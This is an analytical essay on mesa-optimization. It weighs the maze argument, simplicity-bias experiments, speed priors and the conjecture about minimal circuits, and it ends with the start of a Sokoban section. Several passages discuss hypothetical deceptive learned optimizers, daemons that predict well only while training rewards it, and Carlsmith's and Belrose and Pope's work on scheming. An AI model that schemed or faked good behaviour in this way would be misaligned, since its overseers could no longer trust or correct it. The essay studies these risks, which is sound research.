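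Later experiments mostly support this explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more in settings where narrower ones could already learn the general solution. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, a more complex model also needs more examples to reach a comparable test loss.

Extra depth may matter little once a model has the minimum number of layers the procedure requires. Gibson and colleagues needed two layers to reproduce both memorizing and general learning, and adding more than two made no difference to the transition that Goddard and colleagues found in regression.

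Gibson and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the number of tasks at which a network begins to generalize doesn't measure how much it can store. Their network began to form an induction head at about 94 Markov chains, but they estimate that it could eventually memorize up to about 7,000. The lower threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, as expected if a race between circuits sets that threshold. It rose about tenfold when they made memorizing easier by indicating which chain each sequence came from.

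The figure of 7,000 is less certain because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how long networks took to switch from general learning to memorizing. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the networks had memorized, agreed with it.

Learning speed might also explain part of the effect of size on the image tasks. Larger transformers may have learned the general procedure sooner, and some smaller ones might have learned it with more training. A clearer test would keep the number of tasks fixed and train networks of many sizes, from too small to run the procedure to large enough to store every task, until they stopped changing. If the two uses of capacity explain the conflict, the smallest networks should fail on new tasks, larger ones should solve them, and the largest should fail again, at least when memorizing gives a lower loss.

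## The maze argument and the simplicity bias of neural networks

In regression and image classification, networks learned a general procedure when they had many tasks to store. Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a single training environment could produce a mesa-optimizer if its solution is long and training favours short descriptions.

### Storing a route or finding one

In the maze example, a model receives a maze as input and has to output a path from start to finish. During training, the maze is always the same. The model could store the correct turns, or it could contain a procedure that finds a path through any maze. A longer maze requires a longer list of turns but not a longer procedure. Training that selects for short descriptions might therefore produce a model that can solve every maze, even though it has seen only one.

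Hubinger and colleagues give no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose the route passes 2,000 junctions with three ways on at each, and the right choices follow no pattern. One choice out of three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the whole route takes

2,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3,170 bits

A search program of 1,500 bits would be less than half as long. The two lengths are equal at 1,500/1.585 ≈ 946 junctions, and the search program is shorter for any longer route.

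The 2019 formula for varied environments gives the same answer if one bit of program counts as one bit of optimization. With a single instance, search is worth building when it supplies more bits of optimization than it takes to build. This search picks one route out of 3²⁰⁰⁰, so it supplies 3,170 bits and takes 1,500 bits to build.

The argument holds only if the route is hard to compress and the model receives the maze as input. If the correct turns simply alternated between left and right, a few bits would describe them. If the maze were not part of the input, the search program would have to contain a map, which would be longer than the route. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in tasks whose details vary while their broad structure stays the same, such as chess, where one strategy of guided search works in a vast number of positions. By contrast, a classifier trained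 on random noise has no structure to exploit, so no program is shorter than the list of answers.

Even then, the shortest procedure may not be a search in the strict sense of comparing alternatives. A person can get through many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, and this rule is probably shorter than any program that compares routes. It can fail in mazes with detached walls, but it only has to work in the maze used for training. A bias towards short descriptions favours the shortest rule that is good enough, whether or not it is a search.

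### Where the preference could come from

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a base optimizer that looked for the shortest source code could plausibly find an optimizer. They are less sure what to expect from real training methods, but they suggest several ways these might favour simple solutions.

Engineers can build in a preference for simple solutions. Regularization adds a penalty on the parameters. Weight decay is one example, and in the regression experiments it lowered the number of tasks needed for a general solution. Weight sharing makes a network use the same parameters in several places. A convolutional network, for example, applies one small filter at every position in an image, so it can't learn a separate rule for each corner. Sparse connections leave fewer parameters to set.

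A limit on capacity has a similar effect. A model with room for 2,000 bits couldn't store the 3,170-bit route but could hold the search program. Hubinger and colleagues also expect the architecture to create an implicit bias toward simplicity, which could be present even in a very large network without regularization.

An information funnel like DNA is the source of simplicity bias least like current machine learning practice. If a string of a million bits has to determine 100 million connections in a brain, it can't specify them one by one, so it has to contain rules for building them. Hubinger and colleagues think a funnel might appear in machine learning if a system learned to design network architectures, because the system would need one design policy for many different problems.

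It is less clear that a funnel favours search in particular. Only the plan for building the brain has to be compact, and a compact plan could build a brain that learns most of its behaviour from experience. The funnel makes it hard to store answers in advance, which favours learning at runtime at least as much as it favours planning.

### Drawing networks at random

Hubinger and colleagues cite *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) on the architecture's implicit bias. The parameter-function map connects each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes, meaning its output for every possible input. Many settings produce the same function. The probability P(f) that randomly drawn parameters produce a function f is the share of settings that produce it.

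Intuitively, simple functions should have a larger share of the possible parameter settings because they constrain fewer bits. Suppose a network is described by 5,000 bits. If a function requires particular values for 1,500 of them, the other 3,500 can be anything, so 2³⁵⁰⁰ settings produce that function. A function that requires 3,170 particular values leaves only 2¹⁸³⁰ settings. Real parameters don't divide so neatly into fixed and free bits, but the example shows how drawing settings at random could favour functions with short descriptions, even without a reward for simplicity.

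Valle Pérez and colleagues start from a more general result in algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that prints f's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound holds if the map has a short description and many of its inputs lead to the same output. As Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, it describes only the form a bias would take if there is one, so it doesn't prove that a given network is biased. They therefore measured P(f) in a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly.

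The network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave one output of 0 or 1. It had two hidden layers of 40 units. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a 128-bit string describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated each function's complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns.

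All the common functions had low complexity. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸)

By this formula, about 1.1% of random settings should produce the most common function. If all functions were equally likely, that function would almost certainly never appear in ten billion draws. The formula also implies that the most and least likely functions differ by about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can cover only about the first ten. Changing the distribution of the random parameters made very little difference. Measuring complexity instead by the length of the shortest logical expression for the function gave a similar pattern.

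### Weakening the bias

These results concern networks before training. Gradient descent might also favor some functions over others, and some other property of the networks might explain why they do well after training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, describe this as a weakness of the earlier work, which could not change the simplicity bias much to test its effect.

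They found one in the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to the weighted sum in each unit of a network. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Mingard and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped curve. In deep tanh networks, larger random parameters make the output more erratic and weaken the preference for simple functions, but they have little effect on ReLU networks.

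They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the missing answers, and a learner that chose among them at random would get half of the answers right on average. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong simplicity bias made far fewer errors than networks with a weak one. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

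Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with K = 120 are together 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as functions with K = 20. Slightly weakening the bias can therefore make complex functions dominate.

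To predict what trained networks would do, Mingard and colleagues combined this prior with the training data by Bayes' rule. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m training examples perfectly, so its probability after training should be roughly proportional to

P(f)(1 − ε)^m

A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs, for example, gets all 64 examples right about 3.8% of the time. When functions are grouped by complexity, the prediction closely matches the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found. In this small system, then, training mostly preserves the bias that the architecture starts with.

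The evidence from larger systems is weaker. On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks with less simplicity bias also made more errors on new images, but the systems were too large for Mingard and colleagues to calculate the full prediction. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds.

### Choosing a different bias

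The preference for simple functions can't be a property of neural networks in general if an activation function can weaken it. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared many architectures with random parameters. It measured complexity by how rapidly the output changes with the input and by compression, and the measures mostly agreed.

ReLU, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales the activations) pushed networks towards simple functions. Multiplying activations with one another, as attention does, pushed them towards complex functions, as did depth, except in ReLU networks. Transformers combine components from both groups, and with random parameters they produced sequences of low complexity.

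Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect on which functions a network favours, although a wider network can represent more of them. This fits poorly with the regression experiments, in which wider transformers memorized more tasks and seemed to have a weaker penalty on complexity. The two results may be compatible because the first concerns random networks and the second trained ones, where extra width could simply make memorizing easier to learn.

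A year later, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to design activation functions. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve performance on held-out data. For image classification, the resulting function closely resembled the smooth variants of ReLU already in use and improved performance little. On other problems, such as predicting a digit as a number instead of a category, the algorithm found irregular activation functions that performed better, and the networks using them computed more complex functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines how the need for a simplicity bias differs between types of image task.

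One of these experiments resembles the maze, because two solutions fit the training data equally well. Each image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either one was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, which was the simpler solution, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The architecture influenced which solution the network learned. With a different activation function, the network used the photograph much more, although with enough training it again came to rely mainly on the digit.

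Teney and colleagues used plain networks with few layers, so their results may not carry over to large transformers. But the results are a reason not to assume that deep learning has a single simplicity bias, since two base optimizers that differ only in the activation function can have quite different biases.

### Simple functions and short programs

The maze argument concerns the length of a program, whereas the experiments measure the complexity of a network's outputs. The two are connected in theory, because the Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. In practice, compression fails to detect many short programs, such as the random number generator that produced the weight vectors in the regression experiments.

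This difference can reverse the prediction for the maze. If both models were run on every possible maze, the one that stored the route would give the same 2,000 turns each time, so its outputs would be extremely repetitive. The search program would give a different route for almost every maze, and moving one wall could change most of the route. By the measures used in the experiments, the stored route is a much simpler function, even though its program is more than twice as long. A network with this bias should learn to output the stored route whatever maze it receives.

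Training on many mazes would rule out a fixed route, because it would no longer fit the data. The simplicity bias would then apply to the functions that do fit, one of which might be a search. But the maze argument was attractive because it didn't require variety in the training tasks, and this change would add that requirement.

An experiment on addition with wrap-around shows the gap. The rule (x₁ + x₂) mod 27 takes only a few characters of Python, but its output jumps from 26 back to 0, which makes it hard for a ReLU network to learn. Such networks often show "grokking", in which they first memorize the training examples and only much later get the remaining ones right. Teney and colleagues' networks reached the solution about ten times faster with a learned activation function that looked like a sine wave, which repeats as the rule does. The researchers also learned a single activation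 function for 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks, which raised average accuracy from 19.9% with ReLU to 61.5%. These rules are all short to write down, but the activation function largely determined whether the networks could learn them.

Running time also makes the search take far more bits in a plain network than as a program. The program is short because it contains a loop, which reuses the same instructions thousands of times. A plain network runs each layer only once per forward pass, so it needs a separate copy of the instructions for every round. Suppose the search spreads out from the start by one junction per round, and one round takes 1,000 of the program's 1,500 bits. For a route of 2,000 junctions, the copies take two million bits, over 600 times as many as the stored route. A longer maze doesn't make the search shorter than the stored route, because each extra junction adds 1,000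 bits to the search and only 1.585 to the route.

Some path-finding methods need fewer rounds because they do more work in parallel, but they also need wider layers. Either way, a network of fixed depth can only find routes up to a certain length, whereas the 1,500-bit program has no such limit. A recurrent network uses the same parameters at every step, so it can store the loop once instead of copying it. The weight sharing that Hubinger and colleagues list as a source of simplicity bias therefore also affects whether a network can represent a search program compactly. Running the loop still takes time, which training may penalize separately.

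### Simple in which language

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training might produce models that fake good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of a network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the second because training operates on the parameters rather than on a rewritten version of the algorithm.

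The length of a program also depends on the language. Theorists often disregard this because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. Carlsmith isn't sure that this amount is negligible, and in the maze it might not be. If the search program takes 5,000 bits in the network's "language" instead of 1,500, the break-even point moves from 946 junctions to about 3,155, and storing the 2,000-junction route then takes fewer bits than the search program. The search program is still shorter for a long enough maze, but only if the language has loops.

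Of the reasons to expect training to favour simplicity, he is most convinced that an algorithm using fewer parameters leaves more for other purposes, which should improve performance. He also mentions Mingard's evidence that random parameters favour simple functions, though he hadn't examined it in depth. These two reasons lead to very different predictions for a large network. The search program is 1,670 bits shorter than the stored route, a saving of about 100 parameters at 16 bits each. In a network with a billion parameters, freeing 100 of them would hardly improve anything. But if each bit saved doubles an algorithm's share of the parameter space, the search program is 2¹⁶⁷⁰ times as likely as the stored route, however large the network is. We can't tell from the measurements which prediction is right for the maze, since they come mostly from functions with 128 bits of output and aren't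 direct evidence about programs with loops.

A network may also already have part of the search program. Carlsmith notes that the difficulty of representing a goal should be measured by how much the goal adds once the network has a good model of the world. The same applies to search. If another task already requires the network to know how moves change its position, and this knowledge takes 900 of the 1,500 bits, search adds only 600, and the break-even point falls to about 379 junctions. A model trained on only one maze has no other task that requires this knowledge, so search adds all 1,500 bits.

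Belrose and Pope are more sceptical of inferring anything from simplicity. Their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) is mainly about whether AI systems will scheme, but several of its points also apply to search. One is that simplicity can't be used to predict what training will produce if someone defines description length in a language that gives short codes to whatever training tends to produce, because simple algorithms are then likely by definition. Carlsmith makes nearly the same point and calls this "trivial simplicity". The maze argument therefore needs a measure of length that someone can apply before seeing what training produces, and nobody has yet found one that works reliably for networks.

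Belrose and Pope also attack arguments that count possible outcomes. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost none of the functions that fit those examples add other numbers correctly, so counting functions would lead us to expect that networks don't generalize, but they do. This agrees with the result of Mingard and colleagues, whose unbiased learner could only guess. It doesn't undermine the maze argument, which weighs programs by their length instead of giving every function the same weight.

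Belrose and Pope's evidence about which functions networks prefer is more damaging. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement, and that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. They use both points against scheming, but the points also apply to a maze solver, which needs many sequential steps and reacts strongly to small changes in the maze. Training could still produce a maze solver, because gradient descent can find functions that random sampling almost never produces, but both points suggest that short search programs don't have the advantage their length implies.

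Belrose and Pope also argue that a general engine for achieving goals, into which training could insert any goal, would be less efficient than specialized heuristics, because it has to keep information that might matter for some possible goal and can't take advantage of the structure of the task at hand. This counts against a very general planner, but a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense needs only one objective. A maze solver could have the aim of reaching the exit built into its search and still compare routes. If Belrose and Pope are right, the searches that training produces would be narrow and full of task-specific shortcuts, much as the transformers that ran gradient descent had the formula for squared error built into their weights.

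None of these experiments trained a network on a single maze. The closest evidence comes from the regression and image experiments, where networks with few training tasks memorized them, and strong weight decay did not make the image networks generalize. These results are discouraging for a prediction about one environment, but the test isn't quite the same. Memorizing gave a lower loss than the general solution in regression, whereas both are perfect in the maze, so only the bias can determine which one the network learns. An experiment could train recurrent and plain networks on one maze each, using mazes with increasingly long routes, and then test them on new mazes. If the compression argument holds for real training, the recurrent networks should start to solve new mazes once the route is long enough. They should keep repeating the old route if the bias towards functions that hardly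 change with their input is stronger.

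## Minimal circuits and penalties on computation time

The maze argument depends on the length of a program but not its running time. If training also penalizes computation at runtime, it might favor storing the route even in a very long maze.

### Searching once or searching every time

Hubinger and colleagues think of mesa-optimization as training delegating some of the optimization to the model. A model that searches repeats the search for each new input, but precomputation is done once, during training. A time penalty counts only the work at runtime, so it favours precomputation.

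"Risks from Learned Optimization" adds that, in 2019, developers of many systems spent much more computation on training a model than on running it, so doing most of the optimization in training was already an advantage. A time penalty adds to that advantage, so it works against the effect of varied environments.

A penalty on computation time is weaker when the model can save results and reuse them. If a search takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps and the model uses the saved result 1,000 times, the search adds only about 1,049 steps per use. Hubinger makes a similar point in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) about a model that works out what its training rewards. If the model can store its conclusion, the penalty applies only to looking it up.

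The effect also depends on whether the penalty applies to the average or the longest running time. If a model uses a stored answer that takes 2,000 steps for most inputs and searches on one input in 1,000, the searches raise its average by only about 1,047 steps, but its longest run still takes over a million. A penalty on the average could therefore leave a model that searches only when its heuristics fail.

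### The smallest and the shallowest circuit

Hubinger and colleagues state an extreme version of the idea as a conjecture about Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit takes bits as input and passes them through gates that perform simple operations such as AND, OR and NOT. The wiring has no loops, so each gate acts only once each time the circuit runs. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Size measures the total work, and depth measures how long the answer takes if all the gates can work in parallel.

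For example, suppose a circuit has to determine whether an odd number of its eight input bits are 1, using gates that compare two bits and output 1 if they differ. It needs seven gates. If they form a chain, where each gate after the first combines the previous gate's output with one more input bit, the depth is seven. If the gates instead combine the input bits in pairs, then combine the outputs in pairs until one is left, the depth is three.

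The conjecture is that neither a minimal-depth nor a minimal-size circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it speculative and don't prove it. It is trivially true for a single maze, because the output never changes, so a circuit can fix each output wire at 0 or 1 without any gates. The interesting cases are problems with many different inputs.

The claim about depth is somewhat plausible at first. Any yes-or-no question about n input bits has a circuit with a depth of about n + log₂ n, which compares the input in parallel with every input that should produce a "yes". For 100 bits, this is about 108 layers, although the circuit may need up to 2¹⁰⁰ comparisons. A search that takes a million consecutive steps couldn't be the shallowest solution to such a problem.

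However, a search can consider its options in parallel. Suppose a circuit of depth 50 can score one option, and a circuit of depth 5 can pick the better of two scored options. Scoring 1,024 options in parallel and then comparing them in ten rounds takes a depth of 100. With only two options, the depth would be 55. The larger search considers 512 times as many options at less than twice the depth, because options scored in parallel add depth only through the extra rounds of comparison. Every option adds to the circuit's size, so the conjecture looks weaker for depth than for size.

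### Christiano's question

The conjecture grew out of a narrower question. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", an older term for a learned optimizer with its own goals. A daemon might predict a person's behaviour well only because it has realized that training keeps good predictors, and might stop when conditions change.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a prediction task couldn't contain a part that reasons about whether to predict well. If that part always concludes "yes", a smaller circuit could have the "yes" built in. The smaller circuit also couldn't switch to "no" later.

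This removes the reasoning about whether to do the task, but not any search the circuit uses to do it. A circuit that plans directly towards the intended result has no such reasoning to remove. The 2019 conjecture excludes that circuit too, so it also requires that some smaller circuit can always get equally good answers without comparing options.

Christiano expected a proof to be difficult even for his narrower question, partly because nobody had precise definitions of a daemon or of optimization. A daemon could also be cryptographically obfuscated, so that nobody could efficiently work out how its parts contribute to the result. No efficient procedure could then turn the daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem, which rules out the most natural kind of proof. He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic training has a strong simplicity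 bias, but he hoped that work on it would produce useful concepts.

One commenter proposed a counterexample in which the task involves an optimizer. If a circuit has to predict the moves of an opponent who plans, even the smallest circuit that predicts well may have to reproduce that planning. This is a version of the human-modelling condition. Penalizing size removes computation that the task doesn't need, but some tasks may need optimization.

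### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the answer to Christiano's question is probably yes. He uses "deceptive behaviour" broadly, for cases where a model generalizes in a harmful way. His argument starts from the idea that the fastest way to solve some problems may be to learn at runtime. To classify an image according to a set of training examples, for instance, people train a model on the examples, and a circuit might do the same.

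The construction treats each task as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward at each step. V_T(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect in task T. The argument then has five steps:

1. Assume a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least B first searches for a good policy and then runs it. Call this circuit π_learn.
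2. Assume that in at least one of these tasks, T_bad, the policy that π_learn finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, T\*. Its states are all the states of the original tasks, kept separate. Each state keeps its own actions, rewards and rules, and no action leads from one task to another. Each run begins by picking one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and then a starting state from it.
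4. The expected reward in the large task is then the average over the original ones:

   V_T\*(π) = average of V_T(π) over the set

A circuit reaches B in T\* exactly when it reaches an average of B over the set, so the smallest circuit that does so is the same in both cases, and π_learn is the smallest circuit for T\*. Because T\* includes the states of T_bad, this circuit is deceptive in some states of T\*.

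Despite the informal story around it, the proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit has it too. A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any other property could take its place. It doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches either.

This makes the construction easy to apply to mesa-optimization, and replacing "deceptive" with "searches at runtime" removes the need for the second assumption. If the smallest circuit for some set of tasks searches, then so does the smallest circuit for some single task, and the half of the 2019 conjecture about size is false. But the first assumption already contains nearly all of this conclusion. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be much more general and replied that he had included the details about search to make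 the assumptions plausible.

Training also differs from the conjecture's setting because gradient descent doesn't find the smallest circuit, and no efficient method for finding it is known. Allender, Ilango and Vafa (2021), in *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size*, link determining a function's minimum circuit size to several long-standing open questions in complexity theory. A proof or refutation of the conjecture would therefore apply to circuits that training at best approximates.

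### The lookup-table objection

The first assumption drew the most criticism. One commenter asked why the fastest solution would learn a policy instead of having it hard-coded. People use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognizes images directly, but such a program would be faster if they could find it. Selecting the fastest program should remove a search for the same reason it removes deception, and leave only the search's result.

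The extreme case is a giant lookup table. In a deterministic environment, it needs to store only the best sequence of actions, because no other situation will arise. With several possible tasks, a program could use "if" statements to identify the task and then run the stored policy. If the environment is partly random, the table may have to be exponentially larger, and the commenter thought that more abstract shortcuts might then replace it.

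Hubinger had anticipated the lookup table in a footnote. When there are few problems, the smallest circuit is probably a lookup table. But the table grows with every problem added, while a learning algorithm takes constant time per problem, so the table should eventually require more computation than the algorithm.

For example, suppose a search circuit for the mazes needs 100 gates for each of its 2²⁰ steps, or about 105 million gates in total. Suppose a table needs one gate per stored bit, and each route takes 3,170 bits. The table is then smaller than the search circuit only up to about 33,000 mazes. As in the regression experiments, whether stored answers are favored depends on the number of tasks.

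This calculation shows only that the table eventually does worse than search, and a third kind of circuit might do better than both. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, one that curves upwards everywhere, and said it would be surprising if something like gradient descent weren't the fastest method. The commenter accepted that a table wouldn't work for infinitely many inputs, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than learning. On this view, people learn at runtime when they don't know enough about a problem to write down the heuristics.

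Neither of them could settle this, because the disagreement is about the best possible circuit, which may be one nobody has thought of. The string-scrambling game from the discussion of varied environments is a better candidate for a task where heuristics don't help. But it is notoriously difficult to prove that every circuit for a specific problem must be large, so even there the case for search depends on nobody knowing a shortcut.

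### How the penalty counts time

A penalty on circuit size counts every step of a search in full, because each step needs its own gates. Other penalties give steps much less weight, which can reverse the result. Returning to the single maze, suppose that the 3,170-bit route runs in 2,000 steps and the 1,500-bit search program in 2²⁰ steps.

Levin proposed a measure called Kt that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it as

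Kt(x) = min over p of (|p| + log₂ t)

where p is a program that produces x, |p| is its length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs the same as adding one bit to the program. The search program scores 1,500 + 20 = 1,520, and the stored route scores about 3,170 + 11 = 3,181. The search would need to run for about 2¹⁶⁸¹ steps before the stored route had the lower score.

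Suppose instead that the penalty is λ bits for every step. The search then loses if

1,500 + 1,048,576λ > 3,170 + 2,000λ

which is true when λ is above about 0.0016. At that rate, 627 steps cost as much as one bit of program.

| Penalty | Stored route | Search program | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 3,170 | 1,500 | Search |
| Length + log₂ of steps | 3,181 | 1,520 | Search |
| Length + 0.001 per step | 3,172 | 2,549 | Search |
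| Length + 0.01 per step | 3,190 | 11,986 | Stored route |
| Steps only | 2,000 | 1,048,576 | Stored route |

Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior is closely related to Kt. A prior assigns probabilities to possible outputs before any data arrive, and this one gives low probability to outputs that take long to compute. It is based on an algorithm called FAST. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of length |p| ≤ i for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. The search program for the maze would finish in phase 1,520 and the stored-route program in phase 3,181.

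The speed prior also favours the search program, despite its name. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, a program p that runs for t steps contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t to the probability of its output. On a log scale, the prior therefore penalises twice the program's length but only the logarithm of its running time. They also introduce a variant with contributions of 2^(−|p|)/t, which corresponds directly to Kt. Both are speed priors in the sense that the outputs that no program can compute within T steps have a total probability of at most about 1/T.

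An asymptotic preference for fast programs does not favor lookup tables. As a sequence gets longer, programs that are much slower than the fastest ones stop contributing to its probability, but the comparison is only between programs of fixed length that can continue the sequence indefinitely. A table of answers has to grow with the sequence, and its contribution shrinks exponentially as the table gets longer.

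The choice of penalty also affects how well the resulting programs generalize. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. By contrast, *Musings on the Speed Prior* warns that a strong enough penalty on time leads to memorizing everything in a table. It gives the example of spheres bouncing in a box. If only neighbouring spheres collide during training, a program can save time by checking only those pairs, but it will fail when the spheres begin to mix.

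A forum proposal from 2022 combines speed and simplicity through an exchange rate between bits and steps, like λ in the example. According to the proposal, at most reasonable rates, storing a useful fact probably adds less to the combined penalty than working it out again each time. It argues that training can therefore disfavour models that pursue their own goals by working out in each situation what their training rewards. The maze shows why the result depends on the rate, and nobody has measured the rate that ordinary training applies.

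*Musings on the Speed Prior* suggests using circuit size to avoid choosing a rate, because the number of gates is a kind of description length. But this only fixes the balance between speed and simplicity at one point. If one gate counts roughly as one bit, each search step adds at least one bit to the penalty, over 600 times the break-even rate in the maze example. This helps explain why the conjecture is about circuits. It is much less plausible for programs under a logarithmic penalty.

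### The double edge

A time penalty that doesn't eliminate search may change what the search aims for. Hubinger and colleagues call such a penalty a double-edged sword. A mesa-optimizer has to evaluate its options, and working out how each one affects the goal of training can take a lot of computation. Training can reduce this computation by giving the model a proxy, a quantity that is easier to evaluate and correlates with the goal.

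Their example comes from evolution. People care directly about food, company and avoiding pain, which in ancestral environments tended to promote survival and reproduction. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Built-in proxies make this reasoning unnecessary, but pursuing them can stop serving the original goal when the environment changes.

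Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans for each decision. Evaluating a plan by the true goal takes 500 steps, and evaluating it by a proxy takes 5. A stored heuristic considers no plans and takes 100 steps per decision.

| Model | Steps per decision | Training score before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the true goal | 500,000 | 100 |
| Planner with a proxy | 5,000 | 98 |
| Stored heuristic | 100 | 60 |

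The planner with the true goal does best when the penalty is below about 0.004 points per thousand steps, and the stored heuristic does best when it is above about 7.8. Between these rates, a nearly 2,000-fold range, training favours the planner with the proxy. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should appear whenever a proxy saves a lot of computation and barely reduces performance in training. In such cases, a time penalty too weak to remove planning altogether may favour planners that pursue the proxy over those that pursue the true goal.

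In a forum discussion of the 2019 text, a reader suggested that anything that favours heuristics should generally make mesa-optimizers rarer, but also make those that do arise more likely to pursue proxies. In reply, someone accepted this as a rule of thumb but named hard-coded search as an exception, since it seems to help with both problems.

Another complication in Hubinger's construction is that a penalty on a circuit's running time doesn't require the circuit itself to search for fast policies. The fastest search is likely to settle on policies that are easy to find, and those may be simple and slow to run. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* calls the problem of passing the preference for speed on to the inner search "forwarding the guarantee". *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* considers several proposals for doing this. It also restates the original conjecture for programs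 instead of circuits, limited to tasks that don't require deception.

### What limits computation in practice

Ordinary training rarely penalizes computation time explicitly. The most common limit is the network's fixed number of layers. Every input passes through all the layers, so finishing early brings no benefit. A search that fits within those layers carries no direct time penalty, although it competes with other useful computation for them.

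Developers also face a budget. With a total of T steps of computation and k steps per training episode, they can run T/k episodes. Allowing one more step per episode costs them

T/k − T/(k + 1) = T/(k(k + 1))

episodes. With a million steps, going from 10 to 11 steps per episode means about 9,100 fewer episodes. This gives developers a reason to choose fast architectures, but gradient descent doesn't feel the pressure once they have chosen. Some recurrent networks do include it in training. At each step they produce a probability of stopping, and developers can add the expected number of steps to the loss, which creates a linear charge of the kind in the maze example.

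Distillation comes closest to turning search into precomputation. Developers run a slow system, record its outputs and train a faster network to reproduce them. AlphaZero's training is similar because its network learns to predict the moves that the hand-written search prefers. The faster network may store the results as heuristics or learn a quicker search of its own, and its outputs alone don't show which.

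Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, bring back a variable running time. Each additional token takes another forward pass, so developers can penalize time by penalizing length. A simple version of the reward is

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model that tries several approaches uses 8,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while a model that follows one familiar method uses 1,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time. The first earns more on average if λ is below about 0.00004, and the second earns more above that. On easy questions, where both methods are nearly always right, even a tiny penalty favours the shorter one. The same penalty could therefore remove search from easy questions and leave it in place on hard ones.

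A shorter answer doesn't necessarily involve less search, however. The model might drop repetition, explanations or a final check while still comparing the same alternatives. It might also compare them within its forward passes, which a token penalty doesn't cover. Researchers therefore can't tell from accuracy and token counts alone whether a length penalty reduces search. They would have to train otherwise identical models with different values of λ, count the alternatives each one considers and abandons, and test by intervention whether those comparisons determine the answer.

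## Sokoban: planning in a recurrent network

In Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto target squares in a walled grid and cannot pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never move again, and a box pushed onto the nearest target may block the only way to another. A player who looks one move ahead can easily make a level unsolvable long before noticing. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method that solves every level.

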